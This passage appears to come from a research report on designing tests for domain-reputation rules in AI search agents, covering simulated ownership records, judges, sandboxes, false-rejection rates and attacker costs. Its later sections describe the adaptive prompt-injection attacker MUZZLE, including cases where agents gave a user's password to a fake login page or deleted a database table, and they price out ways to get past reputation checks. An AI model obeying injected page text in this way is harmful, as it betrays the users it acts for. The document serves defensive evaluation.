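### Writing the ownership records

Each domain needs current and earlier registration records, a history of its name servers and some archived pages. The advantage of writing these from scratch is that the researchers know who owns each domain. With real records, Muzammil and colleagues had to assume that a domain registered again after deletion had a new owner.

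Half of the domains with new owners should have lapsed and received a new creation date, and the other half should have been sold at auction and kept the old one. Without the auctioned domains, a rule that only uses the creation date would look much better than it is. Some of the domains with the same owner should have innocent changes, such as a new hosting company or a registration that lapsed by accident. The test should count it as an error if a rule penalises these changes.

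*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found that models can weigh a founding year differently from the same age stated in years, so the records should use both wordings equally often.

### Names, order and judges

If a test uses real domains, the model's ratings may reflect what it learned about them in training as well as the records it is shown. Invented domains avoid this problem, but the name alone may still affect the rating. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, a Llama model gave witneygazette.com only a medium rating because it appeared to be a local news site with a narrow scope, although the rating service used for comparison considers the site highly credible.

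Rotating the names solves most of this problem. Each invented name is a new domain in a third of the questions, an old domain with the same owner in another third, and an old domain with a new owner in the rest. There is some evidence that models can start out with no preference between made-up names. When Song and colleagues gave models pairs of invented shops with equally suitable products, the models chose each shop about half the time before any training on those names.

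An invented domain has no past outside the simulated records, so researchers can't use it to test how a model's training data about a previous owner affects its trust in a site. For that they need a second set, made up of real domains that changed hands, some before the model's training data ended and some after. They would first ask each model about each domain with search switched off, to see what information it could give from training alone. They should keep these tests off the live web, because the tests put false text under a real organisation's name.

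Models may also know the answers without searching. Shah and Ozgur asked GPT-5 each question four times without search and dropped any that it answered correctly at least twice. A new test should repeat this check with every model it includes.

To control for order, Song and colleagues showed each list of results once per entry, moving every item along one place each time. With ten results, 100 questions and 12 conditions, this takes 12,000 runs per model for each version of the rule. Using only the top, middle and bottom positions would take 3,600.

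Another model will probably have to judge the answers, and it could share the agent's preference for old domains, so it should see each answer without the domain's name or history. In Song and colleagues' tests, a judge that couldn't see the sources agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The judge should also come from a different company than the agent. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini as both a tested agent and the judge, although Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with its verdicts on a sample.

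Finally, developers need to test a rule on different cases from those they used to tune it. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) put all versions of a question in the same set, either for development or for testing. It used 36 cases with three kinds of attack to develop its defence, then tested the defence on 616 cases that included four new kinds.

### Live tests and sandboxes

In a sandbox, the pages and records stay inside a closed test system. Chen and colleagues worked this way, without publishing false pages or registering domains, and release their full attack pages only to people who agree not to use them on the live web. This protects the public, but fixing the rank leaves out the help an old domain gives a page in getting found. The full risk depends on both parts:

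chance of a bad answer = chance that the page appears × chance that it misleads the agent once it appears

The sandbox measures the second part, but measuring the first requires a live test. Researchers would buy lapsed domains that still have inbound links, register new ones, and ask owners of old sites to host a page. They would submit all the pages to search engines in the same way, to separate the effect of a domain's history from that of indexing. Search engines might leave some identical pages out of their results, so each page should cover a different invented subject, assigned to a domain at random.

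Such a test takes weeks but can be inexpensive. In Guerra and colleagues' study, Google indexed the submitted pages and those on the old domain within 48 hours, but AI companies' crawlers took ten days to find the pages on the old domain. The researchers collected their final answers on day 25, when results had become fairly stable from run to run. The whole study cost $1,080.

They also discarded 34 of their 90 ideas, some of them on ethical grounds, including an invented medical regimen that could have harmed anyone who tried it. They used fictional people and organisations, and took the pages down afterwards. These steps limit the harm, but taking a page down doesn't erase copies that crawlers have already made.

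A bought domain may also receive email or private information meant for its old owner. Researchers should switch off email, avoid collecting visitors' details and contact the former owner before starting. After the test, they should keep the domain registered or offer it back, since a criminal could buy it if it lapsed again. They should not plant even harmless instructions on a live page, because other people's agents might read them.

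### What to report

A rule that blocks every unfamiliar site would have a very low attack success rate but be useless. Testing a rule therefore requires several measures. The first three follow Chen and colleagues.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Attack success | Answers that recommend the false claim, and instructions obeyed |
| Partial shift | Answers that move towards the false claim without recommending it |
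| False rejection | True pages that the agent refuses to use, reported separately for newcomers and honest buyers |
| Accuracy on clean tasks | Correct answers when the test page is absent |
| Price to pass | The least an attacker must spend to get past the rule |

Answers vary even when nothing has changed, so a partial shift means little unless it exceeds the difference between two clean runs.

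The report should also count false claims that came with a warning separately from those that didn't. In Guerra and colleagues' study, only 27% of the answers that cited or used an invented page expressed any doubt about it. Sceptical questions raised the share to 54% for ChatGPT (seven of 13 answers) and 29% for Gemini (five of 17), but didn't significantly reduce how often the pages appeared.

### How many honest sites a rule blocks

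The crossed design has equal numbers of true and false pages, which makes measurement easier but doesn't match the web. To estimate how well a rule would work in practice, researchers have to apply its error rates to realistic numbers of honest and hostile sites.

In the EchoLoc results, Muzammil and colleagues counted 9,171 malicious and 56,795 benign domains among the re-registered ones that Infoblox's customers looked up. A rule that blocked all of these domains would block about 6.2 benign sites for each malicious one.

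A second check can improve this. One such check blocks a re-registered domain only if its subject has changed. The table uses invented figures for this check, with the subject changed on 80% of malicious sites and 20% of benign ones. Another is EchoLoc's classifier, which in testing caught 95% of malicious sites and passed 99% of benign ones.

| What the rule blocks | Malicious sites blocked | Malicious sites missed | Benign sites blocked | Benign sites blocked per malicious site |
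|---|---|---|---|---|
| All re-registered domains | 9,171 | 0 | 56,795 | 6.2 |
| Those with a new subject | 7,337 | 1,834 | 11,359 | 1.5 |
| Those the classifier flags | 8,712 | 459 | 568 | 0.07 |

Blocking everything stops 1,834 more malicious sites than the subject check does, but it also blocks 45,436 more benign ones. It is better only if stopping one more malicious site is worth blocking about 25 more benign ones.

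This calculation overstates the classifier's performance. The classifier's verdicts helped produce the count of 9,171, so the calculation partly tests it against its own output. Its published precision also implies that it wrongly flags closer to 1.8% of benign sites than 1%, so it would block about 1,000 of them instead of 568. And it is meant to detect sites such as casinos and scams, so it might miss a well-written fake review of accounting software.

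The advantage also shrinks when malicious sites are rarer. If only 2% of 10,000 re-registered domains were malicious, the classifier would block 190 malicious sites and 98 benign ones, or about one benign site for every two malicious ones.

On the other hand, blocking a benign site often does the user no harm. The largest group of similar pages that EchoLoc found was half-built sites, mostly white space with a little text, and others were parking pages or "launching soon" notices. A fair test would count how many blocked sites could have helped answer a question.

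### Letting the attacker adapt

These error rates hold only if attackers behave as they did before the rule existed. Once a rule blocks domains whose subject has changed, a sensible attacker will buy a domain that already covered the subject they plan to use. The test therefore needs an attacker who can see when an attempt fails and try something else.

Syros, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, built an automated attacker of this kind for prompt injection. It works in three phases:

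1. It watches the agent do an ordinary task, then ranks the places on the pages it visits where an outsider could add text, such as a comment.
2. It puts a placeholder in the best place to see how the text reaches the model, then writes an instruction to suit that context and revises it until the model seems likely to obey.
3. It runs the whole task with the instruction in place. If the attack fails, it works out whether the agent ignored the text or never saw it. It then rewrites the instruction or moves it.

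A judge model records a partial success if the agent adopts the attacker's goal, and a full success if the agent completes it. For some goals, the software can also check the result directly, for example by testing whether a code repository no longer exists.

MUZZLE found 44 attacks that succeeded fully across four web applications. In one forum test, it presented a fake login page as a step needed to verify the task, and the agent handed over the user's password in four of five runs. In another test, a reply to a classified ad led the agent to delete a table from a separate business database. That attack succeeded only after two rounds of revision, so a test that stopped after one attempt would have missed it.

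Syros and colleagues also compared MUZZLE's instructions with fixed templates from an earlier test. Across 30 runs, MUZZLE's instructions succeeded 86.7% of the time and the templates 20%. The comparison favours MUZZLE because the researchers chose goals that it had already achieved. A smaller experiment, in which MUZZLE could not revise instructions after a failure, shows more clearly what adaptation added. An instruction adapted to its context succeeded in two of five runs when placed where MUZZLE chose, while the template never succeeded there. No instruction succeeded in a random or fixed location.

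Existing detectors did badly against these attacks. Of the nine tested, one caught 90% of the instructions but also flagged 98% of clean pages. The best of the others caught 32% and flagged 5.5% of clean pages. The reported results from the detectors' own tests were nearly perfect for all nine.

These success rates don't predict how current agents would do, since the tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model in agents without dedicated defences. But a successful run took only about 15 minutes, so an attacker could make many attempts.

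### The price of passing the rule

MUZZLE changes the text and where it appears. A test of a domain rule should also let the attacker change the domain's history, by buying a domain at auction, waiting, or keeping the site's old subject. Researchers would give the attacking program a budget and a price for each move, then record the cheapest combination that passes the rule. They should also record the waiting time, because some scammers can't wait months.

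Here is how that might look for the continuity check with a 90-day window. The assumed prices are $10 for a new domain, $2,700 for an established one, and $225 for 100 pages of filler on the old subject.

| Attacker's move | Cost | Wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register a new domain | $10 | None | No old reputation |
| Buy at auction and change the subject at once | $2,700 | None | Loses the old reputation |
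| Buy at auction, keep the old subject for four months, then change it | $2,925 | Four months | Keeps the old reputation |
| Buy at auction and publish a false page on the old subject | $2,700 | None | Keeps the old reputation |
| Post on a trusted platform | About $0 | None | Keeps the platform's reputation |

Someone who buys an old accounting blog to publish fake software reviews passes the check immediately, because the name servers change but the subject doesn't. This attack costs $2,700, the same as it would against a rule that checks only the creation date. The check would still help against casinos that take over former charity sites, but it wouldn't make this attack more expensive unless suitable domains were scarce.

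If a move works only some of the time, its price has to include the failed attempts. A $2,700 purchase that passes 60% of the time costs $4,500 per success on average. If each visit earns $0.20, as assumed earlier, the attacker would need 22,500 visits to break even instead of 13,500.

A rule that required three independent, established sources would raise the price of synthetic consensus to about $8,100, but it would also reject true claims that only one good site had reported.

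The route through a trusted platform is free, so the overall price is about zero however well the rule handles domains. The report should therefore give a price for each route, so developers can see which gap to close. They could close the accounting-blog gap by treating any change of name servers as a possible sale, then use the innocent moves in the simulated records to count how many honest owners would lose their reputation as a result.
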